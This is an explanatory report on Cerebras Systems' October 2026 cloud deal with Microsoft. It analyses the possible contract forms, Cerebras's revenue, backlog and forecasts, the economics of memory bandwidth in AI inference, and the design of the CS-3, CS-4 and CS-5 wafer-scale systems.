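# Why Microsoft added Cerebras wafer-scale systems to its AI compute supply in 2026

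## Microsoft, Cerebras and how AI models are served

On 12 November 2026 the chipmaker Cerebras Systems named Microsoft as a customer. The two companies had signed a cloud agreement in October, and Cerebras expects revenue from it to begin in early 2027 (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026). Microsoft had given no public reasons for the deal by early December, so any explanation has to be inferred from what the machines do well and what Microsoft already has.

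### The two companies

Microsoft rents out computing through its cloud, Azure. Other companies pay to run their software in its data centers or to get answers from AI models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft is a hyperscaler, a company that runs a very large public cloud, like Amazon or Google. It also makes its own AI products, including the Copilot assistants in its office software and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. A machine that Microsoft adds to its supply could in principle serve either its cloud customers or its own products.

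Cerebras, of Sunnyvale, California, designs AI computers around a processor made from nearly a whole silicon wafer, which other makers cut into dozens of chips. According to the prospectus for its stock market listing, some customers buy the machines and install them on their own premises. Others rent time on machines in Cerebras's own cloud, and pay by the week or month, for reserved capacity, or by the token (the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes). Customers can also use the cloud service through other companies' platforms, which by May 2026 included Microsoft Marketplace. Microsoft's customers could buy from Cerebras there, but the arrangement did not put Cerebras machines in Microsoft's data centers. At the time, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, was due to be the first hyperscaler to install any.

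Cerebras's revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025, most of it from hardware. Cloud and other services have since overtaken hardware. In the first half of 2025, hardware brought in $140 million of the $203 million in revenue that Cerebras (2026) reported. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million and hardware $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). The shift is partly deliberate. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, managers told investors in June that they were sending more of the company's production into its own cloud to meet large contracts.

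Cerebras first filed to go public in 2024 but later withdrew amid scrutiny of its relationship with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm that Microsoft backs (Fortune, 2026). It went public in May 2026, pricing its shares at $185 and raising $6.4 billion, which it called the largest semiconductor listing of all time (Cerebras, 2026). The shares rose almost 70% on their first day, according to Garfinkle's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026).

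People had worried about G42 partly because Cerebras depended on it so heavily. G42 provided 85% of revenue in 2024. Its share fell to 24% in 2025, but another 62% came from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, so two customers in one city made up 86% of the year's sales. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is now Cerebras's most important customer. The two companies signed an agreement in December 2025. In January 2026, Cerebras announced it as a deal worth more than $20 billion, and OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion. Wheatley reported that a significant portion of the $26 billion in contracted revenue that Cerebras had yet to earn at the end of September comes from OpenAI. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, has answered that investors understand companies with a few very large customers, and he points to Nvidia as another.

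This explains why Cerebras would want Microsoft as a customer. Microsoft's reasons for the deal are less clear and depend on the work the machines do.

### One request, from prompt to answer

That work is mostly inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Cerebras machines can also train models, but the OpenAI and AWS deals are for inference.

Suppose a programmer pastes several files of code into a chat window and asks a model to find a bug. Software first splits the text into tokens, say 10,000, about as many as in 7,500 words of ordinary English. The model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Suppose it has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in total. (The leading models of 2026 are larger, and many use only some of their weights for each token, which complicates the arithmetic below but doesn't change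 the conclusion.) The calculation runs on an accelerator, a processor built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU.

The first stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the full prompt takes about 1.4 quadrillion operations. An accelerator that performs 2 quadrillion operations a second needs 0.7 seconds for this. Fetching the weights from memory takes far less time, because the accelerator can apply each weight it fetches to many tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

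For every token, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it needs to process later tokens. The machine stores them in the KV cache. A model of this size might have 80 layers and, in each layer, store 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values, at two bytes per number. That is about a third of a megabyte per token, or about 3.3 gigabytes for the programmer's prompt. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text each time it added a token.

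In the next phase, decode, the model writes its output one token at a time. It can't write the tenth token of an answer before the ninth, because the ninth is part of the input for the tenth. For each token, the accelerator has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights again, along with the KV cache, but the arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds at the speed assumed above.

Reading the weights and cache from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. For Nvidia's B200, a widely used accelerator, it is about 8 terabytes per second, based on Cerebras's comparison of the B200 with its own processor. At that rate, reading 73.3 gigabytes of weights and cache takes 9.2 milliseconds, about 130 times as long as the arithmetic. This limits the accelerator to about 109 tokens a second for this user, and a chip with faster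 arithmetic but the same memory would be hardly any faster.

The kind of memory therefore matters a great deal. The B200 and most of its rivals keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and holds a lot of data. SRAM, which is built into the processor itself, is much faster to read but takes up more silicon for the same amount of data, so an ordinary chip has room for only a little. Cerebras's wafer-sized processor is essentially a way to fit a lot of SRAM onto one piece of silicon.

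Generation speed matters more for long outputs than for short answers, where a wait of a few seconds may not bother anyone. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and coding agents repeat this dozens of times in one task. At 47 tokens per second, a plausible speed on a busy machine, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take three and a half minutes. In August Cerebras announced that its systems ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second, which would cut the time to 13 seconds.

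### Speed for one user and output per megawatt

Tokens per second for one user measures how quickly text arrives for a person or program waiting on an answer, which is the speed a customer notices. Total tokens per megawatt measures how much text the machines running on a megawatt of electricity generate each second for all users combined. The operator's income depends more on this total than on the speed for each user, because the total determines how many answers a site can sell.

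These measures pull against each other because of batching. An accelerator that has just read 70 gigabytes of weights to write one token for one user can use the same weights, while it has them, to write a token for somebody else. The weights are common to everyone. Each user's KV cache is private, though, and every extra user adds another 3.3 gigabytes to what the chip must read before anyone gets the next token. Roughly:

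time per token = (weights + users × KV cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

Suppose each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so a megawatt runs 500 of them. If every user has a 10,000-token prompt like the programmer's, the results are as follows.

| Users per accelerator | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second per megawatt |
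|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 GB | 109 | 55,000 |
| 10 | 103 GB | 78 | 388,000 |
| 30 | 169 GB | 47 | 710,000 |

Moving from one user to thirty cuts each user's speed by more than half but multiplies output per megawatt by 13. An operator that gave every user the fastest service on this hardware would have to charge about 13 times as much per token to earn the same from the site. These figures are best cases because the formula leaves out prefill, traffic between chips and idle time, but real systems have the same tradeoff between speed and output. An operator can also offer some customers fast service at a high price and others slow service at a low price.

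A different machine can change this tradeoff. More memory bandwidth improves both columns, provided the memory can also hold the weights and every user's cache and the machine does not draw too much more power. An operator therefore learns little from a speed record without a power figure.

Company announcements seldom give both the speed for one user and the total output. In its August release, Cerebras gives a speed of 750 tokens per second for one user. It also claims that pairing its machines with AMD chips, so that each handles a different stage of the request, raises total throughput by "up to 5x". The release does not specify whether this increase is per Cerebras machine or per megawatt. The difference is large because the AMD chips use electricity too. If they doubled the power draw, five times the output per Cerebras machine would be two and a half times the output per megawatt.

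### Why data centers come in megawatts

The industry used to measure computing capacity in servers or chips, but now mostly measures it in megawatts of electrical power. OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras is for 750 megawatts over several years at a little over $20 billion, or about $27 million per megawatt. Cerebras describes its own data centers, running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, as "more than 600 MW".

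One reason is that electricity, and sites that can get it, are often in short supply. On its June earnings call, Cerebras described a "dog fight" for data center capacity, Converge Digest reported. A company can't serve models from its chips without a powered building to put them in. Cerebras also says power is the largest operating expense in AI computing, though it has an interest in saying so because it argues that keeping data on one big chip saves energy.

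Megawatts are also a more practical unit than chip counts, because chips differ so much. One Cerebras processor has 58 times the area of a B200 chip, and next year's version of either will do more than this year's. A building's grid connection changes far more slowly than the machines inside it, so a customer signing for several years can fix the megawatts now and decide on the exact equipment later.

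Because a watt is one joule per second, tokens per second per megawatt equals tokens per megajoule, an ordinary measure of energy efficiency. In the example above, generating a token takes 18 joules when the system serves one user and 1.4 joules when it serves thirty together.

Megawatt figures still need some care. Some cover everything a site draws from the grid, and others cover only the computing equipment. If cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to what the machines use, a site with a 100-megawatt connection has 80 megawatts for the machines. The amount of service a megawatt can support also varies. With the accelerators in the table, one megawatt could serve 500 people at 109 tokens a second each or 15,000 people at 47.

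## What Microsoft agreed to in October 2026

Cerebras made the agreement public on 12 November. In its third-quarter earnings release, published just after the stock market closed, the company mentioned a "cloud deal with a top three hyperscaler" without naming the customer, and said details would follow in 2027. On the analyst call that followed, Feldman named Microsoft and said the two companies had signed about a month earlier. Wheatley quotes him as saying, "We believe revenue begins to show up in quarter one of fiscal 2027." That quarter runs from January to March, since Cerebras's fiscal year matches the calendar year.

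Little else about the agreement is public. Feldman gave no financial terms, according to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026). ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026), a Russian report on the call, describes Microsoft as the third hyperscaler to choose Cerebras equipment, after Amazon and Oracle. That count fits 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of the results, which lists "commercial wins with two additional hyperscalers" beside the cloud deal. Those two are probably Amazon and Oracle, though the summary doesn't name them.

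Every published detail comes from Cerebras, which had good reason to publicize the deal. Its shares had closed that day at $97.75, 47% below their price at the May listing, and by the next morning they were trading at $115.06. Still, there is little serious doubt that the deal exists, because Feldman was speaking on an earnings call, where inventing a customer would invite shareholder lawsuits. The deal's size can't be inferred from the rise in the share price, because Cerebras also beat analysts' revenue estimates and raised its 2026 forecast on the evening of the call, and either could have moved the price on its own.

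### Hosting, installation and resale

A "cloud deal" between a chipmaker and a cloud company could take at least three forms, which differ in who pays for the machines and electricity.

Under a hosting contract, Cerebras builds the machines, finds a building with power and runs everything. Microsoft pays to use the machines over time and reaches them through a network connection. Cerebras has to spend money before Microsoft's payments come in. It reported in August that it spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. Buildings are a separate commitment. *Cerebras Secures 40MW at Digi Power X Alabama Facility* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes a ten-year, $1.1 billion lease for 40 megawatts in Columbiana, Alabama, at a data center that was still under development when the two companies signed. The lease comes to $2.75 million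 per megawatt per year, excluding the machines.

A host can bill its customer for part of this. Cerebras records the money customers pay to cover data center costs as pass-through revenue. In the second quarter it collected $14.5 million this way against costs of $14.1 million, so it added almost no markup. Under a hosting contract, Microsoft could therefore end up paying for the electricity even though the utility bills Cerebras or its landlord.

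Under an installation contract, the machines go into Azure data centers, and Microsoft provides the building, cooling and power. Microsoft might buy the machines outright and pay for them at the start, or Cerebras might keep ownership, finance the hardware and charge Microsoft for its use. This choice affects how much cash Cerebras needs, and Feldman said on the November call that the company was weighing its financing options.

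Resale requires the least of Microsoft. Azure customers would buy a Cerebras service through Microsoft, paying by the token, and Microsoft would keep a share. Cerebras would pay for the machines and the power, as it does for its other cloud customers. Microsoft would not have to promise to buy anything, although a contract could include a guaranteed minimum.

The form of the deal helps explain why Microsoft wanted it. Hosting would add to Azure's computing capacity and come with its own building and electricity. Installation would use Azure's existing power, so each megawatt for Cerebras machines would be unavailable for Nvidia's. Microsoft would accept that only if it expected more speed or revenue per megawatt from Cerebras machines than from Nvidia's. Pure resale would add a product to the Azure catalog but no capacity that Microsoft controls.

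Contracts can mix these forms. A cloud company can install the machines in its own buildings and sell the service under its own name, which is roughly what Amazon and Oracle have arranged.

### The OpenAI, Amazon and Oracle contracts

OpenAI's contract is the clearest example of hosting. The companies said in January that Cerebras would host the 750 megawatts and build them in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). The joint announcement gave no price, but people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg it was worth more than $10 billion. By June, Cerebras valued it at more than $20 billion. Either the contract had grown or the first estimate was far too low, so any early figure for the Microsoft deal will also deserve caution.

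OpenAI also helped pay for the construction with a working capital loan, $918 million of which was still on Cerebras's balance sheet at the end of June. A customer that wants hosted capacity quickly can thus lend the host money to build it, which makes the division between who pays and who owns less clear than the three forms suggest. It is unknown whether Microsoft has lent or prepaid anything.

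On its June earnings call, Cerebras announced a newly signed definitive agreement with Amazon to deploy Cerebras machines in AWS data centers, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Amazon will sell access to the machines through Bedrock, its service for using AI models from several companies. Cerebras expects the Bedrock service to start in the first quarter of 2027, with its machines handling one stage of each request.

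Amazon also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 2,696,678 Cerebras shares at $100 each. Companies often let customers earn warrants by spending money with them. At the listing price of $185, Amazon would have gained $85 per share, making the full warrant worth $229 million. At the closing price on 12 November, exercising it would have lost money. At the next morning's price of $115.06, it was worth about $41 million.

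In effect, a customer warrant is a discount that the supplier pays in shares. Accounting rules treat it that way, and Cerebras has to subtract the cost from its official revenue as it recognizes the sales. Managers prefer to cite core revenue, an adjusted figure that adds this cost back and leaves out the pass-through income. For the second quarter the calculation ran as follows, in millions of dollars:

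core revenue = 180.1 (official revenue) − 14.5 (pass-through) + 44.3 (warrants) = 209.9

No warrant for Microsoft is publicly known. If there were one, the headline price of the deal would also overstate what Microsoft pays.

Oracle, whose cloud is smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's, announced its agreement in October. Feldman said in November that the hardware would go into Oracle's data centers and that the inference service should open in summer 2027, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达劲敌”盘后大涨17%！Cerebras业绩大幅超预期 拿下微软订单* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. Cerebras appears to treat the agreement as a sale of machines. ServerNews reports core hardware revenue of $86 million for the third quarter and adds that this excludes the Oracle agreement, which there would be little reason to mention if the agreement were for hosted capacity. If it is a sale, Oracle would pay for the machines as well as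 for the space and power. The price is not public.

### Which form fits the Microsoft deal

The term "cloud deal" suggests that Cerebras will host the machines for Microsoft. Cerebras reports cloud revenue separately from hardware revenue, and in August it used "cloud capacity agreements" for new contracts with Cognition and Lovable, two companies that make AI coding tools. It used a different term, "commercial wins," for its deals with two other hyperscalers. That contrast supports this reading if the two are Amazon and Oracle, which are putting Cerebras machines in their own buildings.

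The schedule also suggests that Microsoft is renting machines in someone else's building. Microsoft signed in October, and Cerebras expects revenue within three to six months. Oracle announced its agreement in the same month but doesn't expect to open its service until the summer. Amazon signed its definitive agreement in June for a service that should start in the first quarter of 2027, at least six months later. Preparing a data center for unfamiliar machines takes time, and a customer that rents machines in someone else's building can skip most of that preparation.

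Neither argument is strong. A "cloud deal with a hyperscaler" might only mean a deal with a cloud company. The schedule is also weak evidence, because a supplier can book the sale of a machine when the customer takes delivery, long before any service opens. If Microsoft were buying hardware, revenue could appear in the first quarter even if Azure customers had no access until autumn. Feldman was also keen on hardware sales that evening. Speaking specifically about selling machines, he told analysts that "long lead times in GPUs and more expense creates opportunity for us".

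Cerebras expects its cloud revenue to stay about level in the fourth quarter because it lacks data center space, and new space will start to open in December at the earliest, according to ServerNews. If Cerebras hosted systems for Microsoft, it would have to use that new space, and Microsoft would compete for it with OpenAI, which already wants more than Cerebras can supply. Installing the systems in Azure data centers would avoid this problem because Microsoft would supply the power. The two hyperscalers most like Microsoft both chose to install Cerebras systems in their own data centers.

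Resale alone is the least likely of the three. Cerebras was already selling its cloud service through Microsoft Marketplace in May, so a contract signed five months later probably adds something to that arrangement. It could still be a closer form of resale, in which Microsoft offers Cerebras's fast service under its own name and bills customers itself. But the contract would then have to specify where the machines are installed and who pays for them.

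On balance, hosting is somewhat more likely than installation. One sentence from either company about the location of the machines could reverse that.

### Why the backlog does not show the size

Some observers suspect that the Microsoft deal is small. Wheatley notes that Cerebras's backlog rose only from $25 billion to $26 billion in the quarter, and writes that this does little to settle concerns that the deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft are all small. If three of the world's largest cloud companies had placed big orders, the backlog should have grown much more.

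The dates rule this inference out, because Microsoft signed in October, after the period covered by both backlog figures. The backlog (contracted but unearned revenue, which accountants call remaining performance obligations) was $25.4 billion on 30 June and $26.1 billion on 30 September. ServerNews also reports that the September figure excludes both Microsoft and Oracle.

The increase doesn't include Amazon's contract either. Cerebras announced the signed agreement on 23 June, a week before the earlier of the two totals, so any firm commitment in it should already have been part of that $25.4 billion. The rise over the summer therefore includes none of the three hyperscaler deals.

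It measures the contracts that Cerebras signed or extended between July and September. Revenue that the company earns leaves the backlog, so a rough estimate of new business has to add it back:

new contracts = closing backlog − opening backlog + revenue earned from the backlog

The two totals differ by $0.7 billion. Cerebras earned $0.2 billion in the quarter. If all of it came out of the backlog, new contracts amounted to about $0.9 billion. Some of that probably came from OpenAI, which expanded its agreement during the quarter, according to ServerNews.

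东方财富网 attributes the whole $26.1 billion to OpenAI, while Wheatley reported that OpenAI accounts for a significant portion of it. Wheatley's version is more credible because Cerebras publishes the figure for the company as a whole and has signed capacity agreements with other customers. An unused $20 billion OpenAI contract would make up 77% of the total.

The backlog total for 31 December will be the first that can include Microsoft, and Cerebras should publish it with its annual results in early 2027. If the company earned $0.3 billion from the backlog in the fourth quarter and reported a closing total of $30 billion, new contracts would come to $4.2 billion, but that sum would cover Microsoft, Oracle and every other customer that signed in those three months. A total that barely moved wouldn't rule out a large Microsoft contract, because the backlog includes only what customers have committed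 to buy. If Microsoft pays by the token with no minimum, or can cancel without a penalty, the contract could bring in a lot of money over the years and add little to the backlog.

### What the 2027 forecast implies

Cerebras expects to triple its revenue in 2027, a forecast it made before the Microsoft deal. On 12 August, two months before the signing, its chief financial officer, Bob Komin, said the company planned to "more than triple revenue in 2027". Cerebras forecasts core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, and tripling the middle of that range gives $2.85 billion, the figure in 东方财富网's report.

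The forecast has risen in dollars since then only because Cerebras raised its estimate for 2026, a year in which it expects no revenue from Microsoft. The multiple is still three. In August Cerebras expected revenue of $880 million to $890 million for 2026, and three times the middle of that range is about $2.66 billion. The forecast is now $2.85 billion, an increase of just under $200 million.

A large Microsoft deal could still have left the forecast multiple unchanged. Cerebras can already sell all the capacity it can bring online, so a new customer changes who gets that capacity and may leave the year's total revenue about the same. 24/7 Wall St. reports that Cerebras has secured 700 megawatts of data center capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, and OpenAI alone has contracted for 750 by the end of 2028. Komin may also have allowed in August for contracts he expected to sign.

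The forecast increase over 2026 is $1.9 billion for all customers, and OpenAI has a claim to a large part of it. If the forecast is right, Microsoft's payments in 2027 should therefore be well below that amount. A hosting contract would also be limited by power capacity. If Cerebras builds OpenAI's 750 megawatts in three equal stages, one a year from 2026 to 2028, OpenAI will have 500 by the end of 2027, leaving about 200 of the secured megawatts for Microsoft and every other cloud customer. Cerebras could sign more leases, and machines in Azure data centers would not count against the limit.

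Below the ceiling, revenue in one year is a poor guide to the size of a contract, because it depends so much on when the machines start work. OpenAI's price was roughly $27 million per megawatt. If we assume, for illustration, that this covers four years, the rate is about $6.7 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, Microsoft would pay about $330 million in 2027 for either 50 megawatts running from 1 January or 200 megawatts running from 1 October, although the second contract would be four times as large.

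Revenue from OpenAI's contract with Cerebras began slowly. In the six months after the December signing, Cerebras earned $209 million from all its cloud customers combined, about 1% of the OpenAI contract's value, so early revenue gave little indication of the deal's size. Feldman said Microsoft revenue "begins to show up" in the first quarter, which is compatible with a similar start.

Much of the revenue forecast for 2027 should arrive late in the year. Cerebras expects core revenue of $310 million to $330 million in the fourth quarter of 2026. To reach $2.85 billion for 2027 with equal increases, its quarterly revenue would have to rise by about $157 million each quarter, reaching almost $950 million in the fourth quarter of 2027. The second half would then bring in 61% of the year's revenue.

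Hosted capacity does not have to supply all of this growth. Cerebras expects cloud revenue to stay near $145 million in the fourth quarter of 2026, which leaves $165 million to $185 million for hardware, about twice the third-quarter figure. Hardware revenue is uneven because one large shipment can account for much of a quarter's total. It was $110.6 million in the first quarter, according to The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Reports Q1 2026 Revenue of $193.4 Million*, and half that in the second. Cerebras evidently plans large shipments for the end of the year, possibly including Oracle's. If such sales continue into 2027, they could include purchases by Microsoft, so the forecast fits installation as well as it fits hosting.

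The model of computer Microsoft will use is also uncertain. Cerebras plans to move from its CS-3 to the CS-4 in the first quarter of 2027, when it also expects its first revenue from Microsoft. Production of the CS-5 should begin around the middle of that year. A contract measured in megawatts would allow Microsoft to start with the CS-3 and move to newer machines later, or to wait for the CS-4.

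| Point | Status in early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft is the customer | Disclosed | Feldman, on the November earnings call |
| The agreement is a "cloud deal" | Disclosed | Cerebras's earnings release |
| The companies signed in October 2026 | Disclosed | Feldman, on the call |
| Revenue should start in January to March 2027 | Disclosed, as an expectation | Feldman, on the call |
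| More details will come in 2027 | Disclosed | Cerebras's earnings release |
| The $26.1 billion backlog excludes the deal | Reported | ServerNews; the dates also require it |
| Cerebras hosts the machines | Inferred, with low confidence | The word "cloud" and the early start of revenue |
| Microsoft will pay well under $1.9 billion in 2027 | Inferred, with fair confidence | Cerebras's forecast and its commitments to OpenAI |
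| The deal is small | Not supported | The backlog figure predates the signing |
| Price, length and any guaranteed minimum | Unknown | |
| Megawatts, location and model of machine | Unknown | |
| Who pays for the machines and the power | Unknown | |
| Any warrant, loan or prepayment | Unknown | |
| Services and AI models that will run on the machines | Unknown | |

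## How a wafer-scale system generates text quickly

Whatever form the contract takes, the main thing Cerebras has to offer Microsoft is fast decode, and its advantage there comes from memory bandwidth.

### The ceiling for one user

Memory bandwidth limits the speed for one user as follows:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model might use 100 billion weights for each token, at one byte per weight. These weights are its active parameters. Most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts, so the active parameters can be a small fraction of the total.

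The machine must read 100 gigabytes to generate each token. Nvidia's current GPU, Rubin, holds 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 19.2 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia. At that rate, it could generate at most 192 tokens per second for one user of this model. The WSE-3, the processor in Cerebras's CS-3, reads its SRAM at 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second, which raises the limit to 210,000 tokens per second, about 1,100 times Rubin's. The model would need three wafers, but they would work on each token in turn, so the reading would still take 4.8 microseconds per token.

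At that speed, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck instead of memory. Each token needs about 200 billion operations. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the wafer's usable arithmetic rate at 15.6 quadrillion operations per second. The arithmetic for each token therefore takes 12.8 microseconds, longer than reading from memory, which lowers the ceiling to 78,000 tokens per second. On the Rubin GPU, the same arithmetic takes about 11 microseconds, while reading from memory takes 5,200.

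### Why real machines run slower

Actual speeds are far below these ceilings. In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) calculated the ceiling for a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs running GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model. Together, the GPUs read 64 terabytes per second. At four bits per weight, generating each token requires reading about 21 gigabytes, so the ceiling is 3,047 tokens per second. At eight bits, it is about half that. The best speeds they report at eight bits were 494 tokens per second with a 1,000-token prompt and 340 with an 8,000-token prompt, and both required special software called TileRT. The best earlier result for the longer prompt was 181 tokens per second, on a rack of 72 newer GPUs.

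At 340 tokens per second, each token takes 2.9 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes only 0.7. The GPU spends most of the other 2.2 milliseconds waiting. It normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. Each must start, synchronize with the others and write its intermediate results back to memory. TileRT merges them into a single program that stays on the GPU throughout decode.

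Spreading a model over more GPUs adds bandwidth. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs reads 1,400 terabytes per second, which raises the ceiling in the 100-billion-parameter example to 14,000 tokens per second and cuts the wafer's bandwidth advantage from 1,100 times to 15 times. But GPUs that share a layer have to combine their partial results before starting the next layer. Suppose a model has 80 layers, the GPUs exchange results twice in each, and each exchange takes 5 microseconds. The exchanges alone would take 0.8 milliseconds per token, so adding GPUs could not raise the speed above 1,250 tokens per second. Nvidia acknowledges that when a machine serves few users, this coordination can take more time than the extra chips save.

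Cerebras machines fall even further below their ceiling. Independent tests of large and medium-sized models have found speeds of roughly 1,000 to 1,900 tokens per second. The extra bandwidth removes the largest delay in decode, but results still have to travel between cores in every layer, and between wafers if the model is large. A commercial service also shares its machines among many users.

Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together in one pass. Bandwidth still limits how many passes the large model can make per second, but each pass may yield several tokens.

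Batching helps GPUs much more than wafers, which have little to gain from larger batches once their arithmetic units are busy. In the example, a Rubin GPU could serve about 450 users before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. It would then write about 87,500 tokens per second in total, slightly more than the wafer's theoretical 78,000, although each user would still get only 192. In practice, the users' KV caches would use up the GPU's memory and bandwidth well before it reached 450 users. GPUs also produce much less in total when they serve each user faster. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each GPU by a factor of 30.

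### Making one processor from a whole wafer

A chip factory prints circuits on a wafer one rectangle at a time, and no rectangle can be larger than about 858 square millimeters. Most chipmakers then cut the wafer along the narrow strips between the rectangles. For the WSE-3, the manufacturer TSMC prints the same pattern 84 times in a 12-by-7 grid. Cerebras runs wires across the strips and keeps the grid whole to make a single square processor 21.5 centimeters on a side.

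The processor has 900,000 working cores, and SRAM takes up half of its area. The 44 gigabytes of SRAM come to about 49 kilobytes per core. Each core reads its own share at only about 23 gigabytes per second, slower than the main memory of an ordinary laptop. The total bandwidth is enormous because all 900,000 cores read at once, each from memory right beside it. During decode, a core multiplies the weights it holds by the numbers that arrive from its neighbors and passes on the results. This traffic stays on the wafer, so it takes less time and energy than sending data between chips.

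Every wafer has defects. According to Xie and colleagues, factories typically lose more than half of ordinary processors near the maximum printable size, so a chip 50 times larger would almost never work if it had to be flawless. Cerebras tolerates defects by using very small cores and including many spares. The wafer carries 970,000 cores, each about a twentieth of a square millimeter, and the design can do without 70,000 of them. For each batch of wafers, Cerebras orders custom masks (the stencils for printing circuits) for the upper layers of wiring, which route signals around the bad cores. The masks add to the cost, but nearly every wafer is usable.

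The processor draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly one volt, or around 25,000 amperes. Wiring from the edge couldn't carry that current to the middle, so Cerebras places 84 power converters behind the wafer, one for each printed rectangle. Water cools the other side, flowing through fine channels in a copper plate pressed against the silicon. The silicon, copper and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, which would crack a conventional package of this size. Cerebras therefore lets the plate slide against the wafer and connects the wafer to the board through a flexible layer.

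The CS-3's cooling needs could complicate installing it in another company's data center. It needs about 100 liters of water per minute, nearly three times as much per kilowatt as the standard design for Nvidia's racks. At Cerebras's Oklahoma site the water reaches the machines at about 21°C, while Nvidia allows up to 45°C for its Rubin racks. Outside air can often cool water to 45°C, but cooling it to 21°C usually requires chillers, which use electricity that could otherwise run processors. If Microsoft wanted to put CS-3s in an Azure building designed for GPUs, it might have to add chillers.

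### The CS-3, CS-4 and CS-5

Cerebras launched the CS-3 in March 2024. Its press release, Cerebras (2024), lists four trillion transistors for the WSE-3 and a peak of 125 petaflops, or 125 quadrillion operations per second. That peak is eight times the usable rate in the calculation above because Cerebras assumes that seven of every eight numbers are zero and that the processor can skip them, which is seldom possible with ordinary language models. The usable rate is still about four times that of a Rubin GPU at 16 bits per number. At four bits, which operators increasingly use for inference, Nvidia rates the GPU at 35 petaflops, more than twice the wafer's usable rate.

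| | CS-3 | CS-4 | CS-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Since 2024 | First shipments in the third quarter of 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
| Processors | One WSE-3 | Three WSE-3 Turbos | New wafer-scale engine |
| SRAM per wafer | 44 GB | 44 GB | Not announced |
| Memory bandwidth per wafer | 21 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s | Not announced |
| Advertised arithmetic per wafer | 125 petaflops | 250 petaflops | Not announced |
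| Arithmetic without skipped zeros | 15.6 petaflops | About 31 petaflops | Not announced |
| Connection to other machines, per wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s | Not announced |
| Delay from wafer to wafer | 5 microseconds | As low as 2 microseconds | Not announced |
| Power | About 25 kW | An estimated 125 to 135 kW | Not announced |

The CS-4 uses the WSE-3 Turbo, which is the same silicon as the WSE-3 but runs at about twice the clock speed (ServeTheHome, *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System*, 2026). Cerebras also rebuilt everything around the wafer. Each wafer now sits in a removable unit with its own power conversion, water connections and networking, and a rack holds three of these units.

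Cerebras promises up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3 on its CS-4 product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*. The higher clock can't account for that gain. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimate in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that power per wafer nearly doubles along with speed, so efficiency improves slightly at best. Much of the promised gain probably comes from running prefill on other companies' chips, a change Cerebras credits with a factor of five.

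The other headline claim is that the CS-4 runs up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. Sacra's *Cerebras*, a company profile, links this to a speed of more than 4,400 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. That implies a GPU speed of about 147 tokens per second. The independent tester Artificial Analysis has measured GPU services running the same model at more than 600 tokens per second, so the CS-4 would be closer to seven times as fast as the best of them.

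Cerebras has published only targets for the CS-5. Its *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) gives a target of up to 10,000 tokens per second for each user on models like gpt-oss-120b. For models with trillions of parameters, the targets are up to 5,000 tokens per second for each user and 3 million tokens per second per megawatt. A machine that met both of these targets at once would serve 600 users per megawatt at full speed.

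Adding memory will be harder. The first three engines had 18, 40 and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, and the last increase was small because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking from one manufacturing process to the next. A new wafer can hold little more SRAM than the current one unless Cerebras gives up some of the area it now uses for arithmetic. In the longer term, Cerebras plans to stack DRAM, a denser kind of memory, on top of the wafer in the CS-6.

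### Fitting a large model into 44 gigabytes

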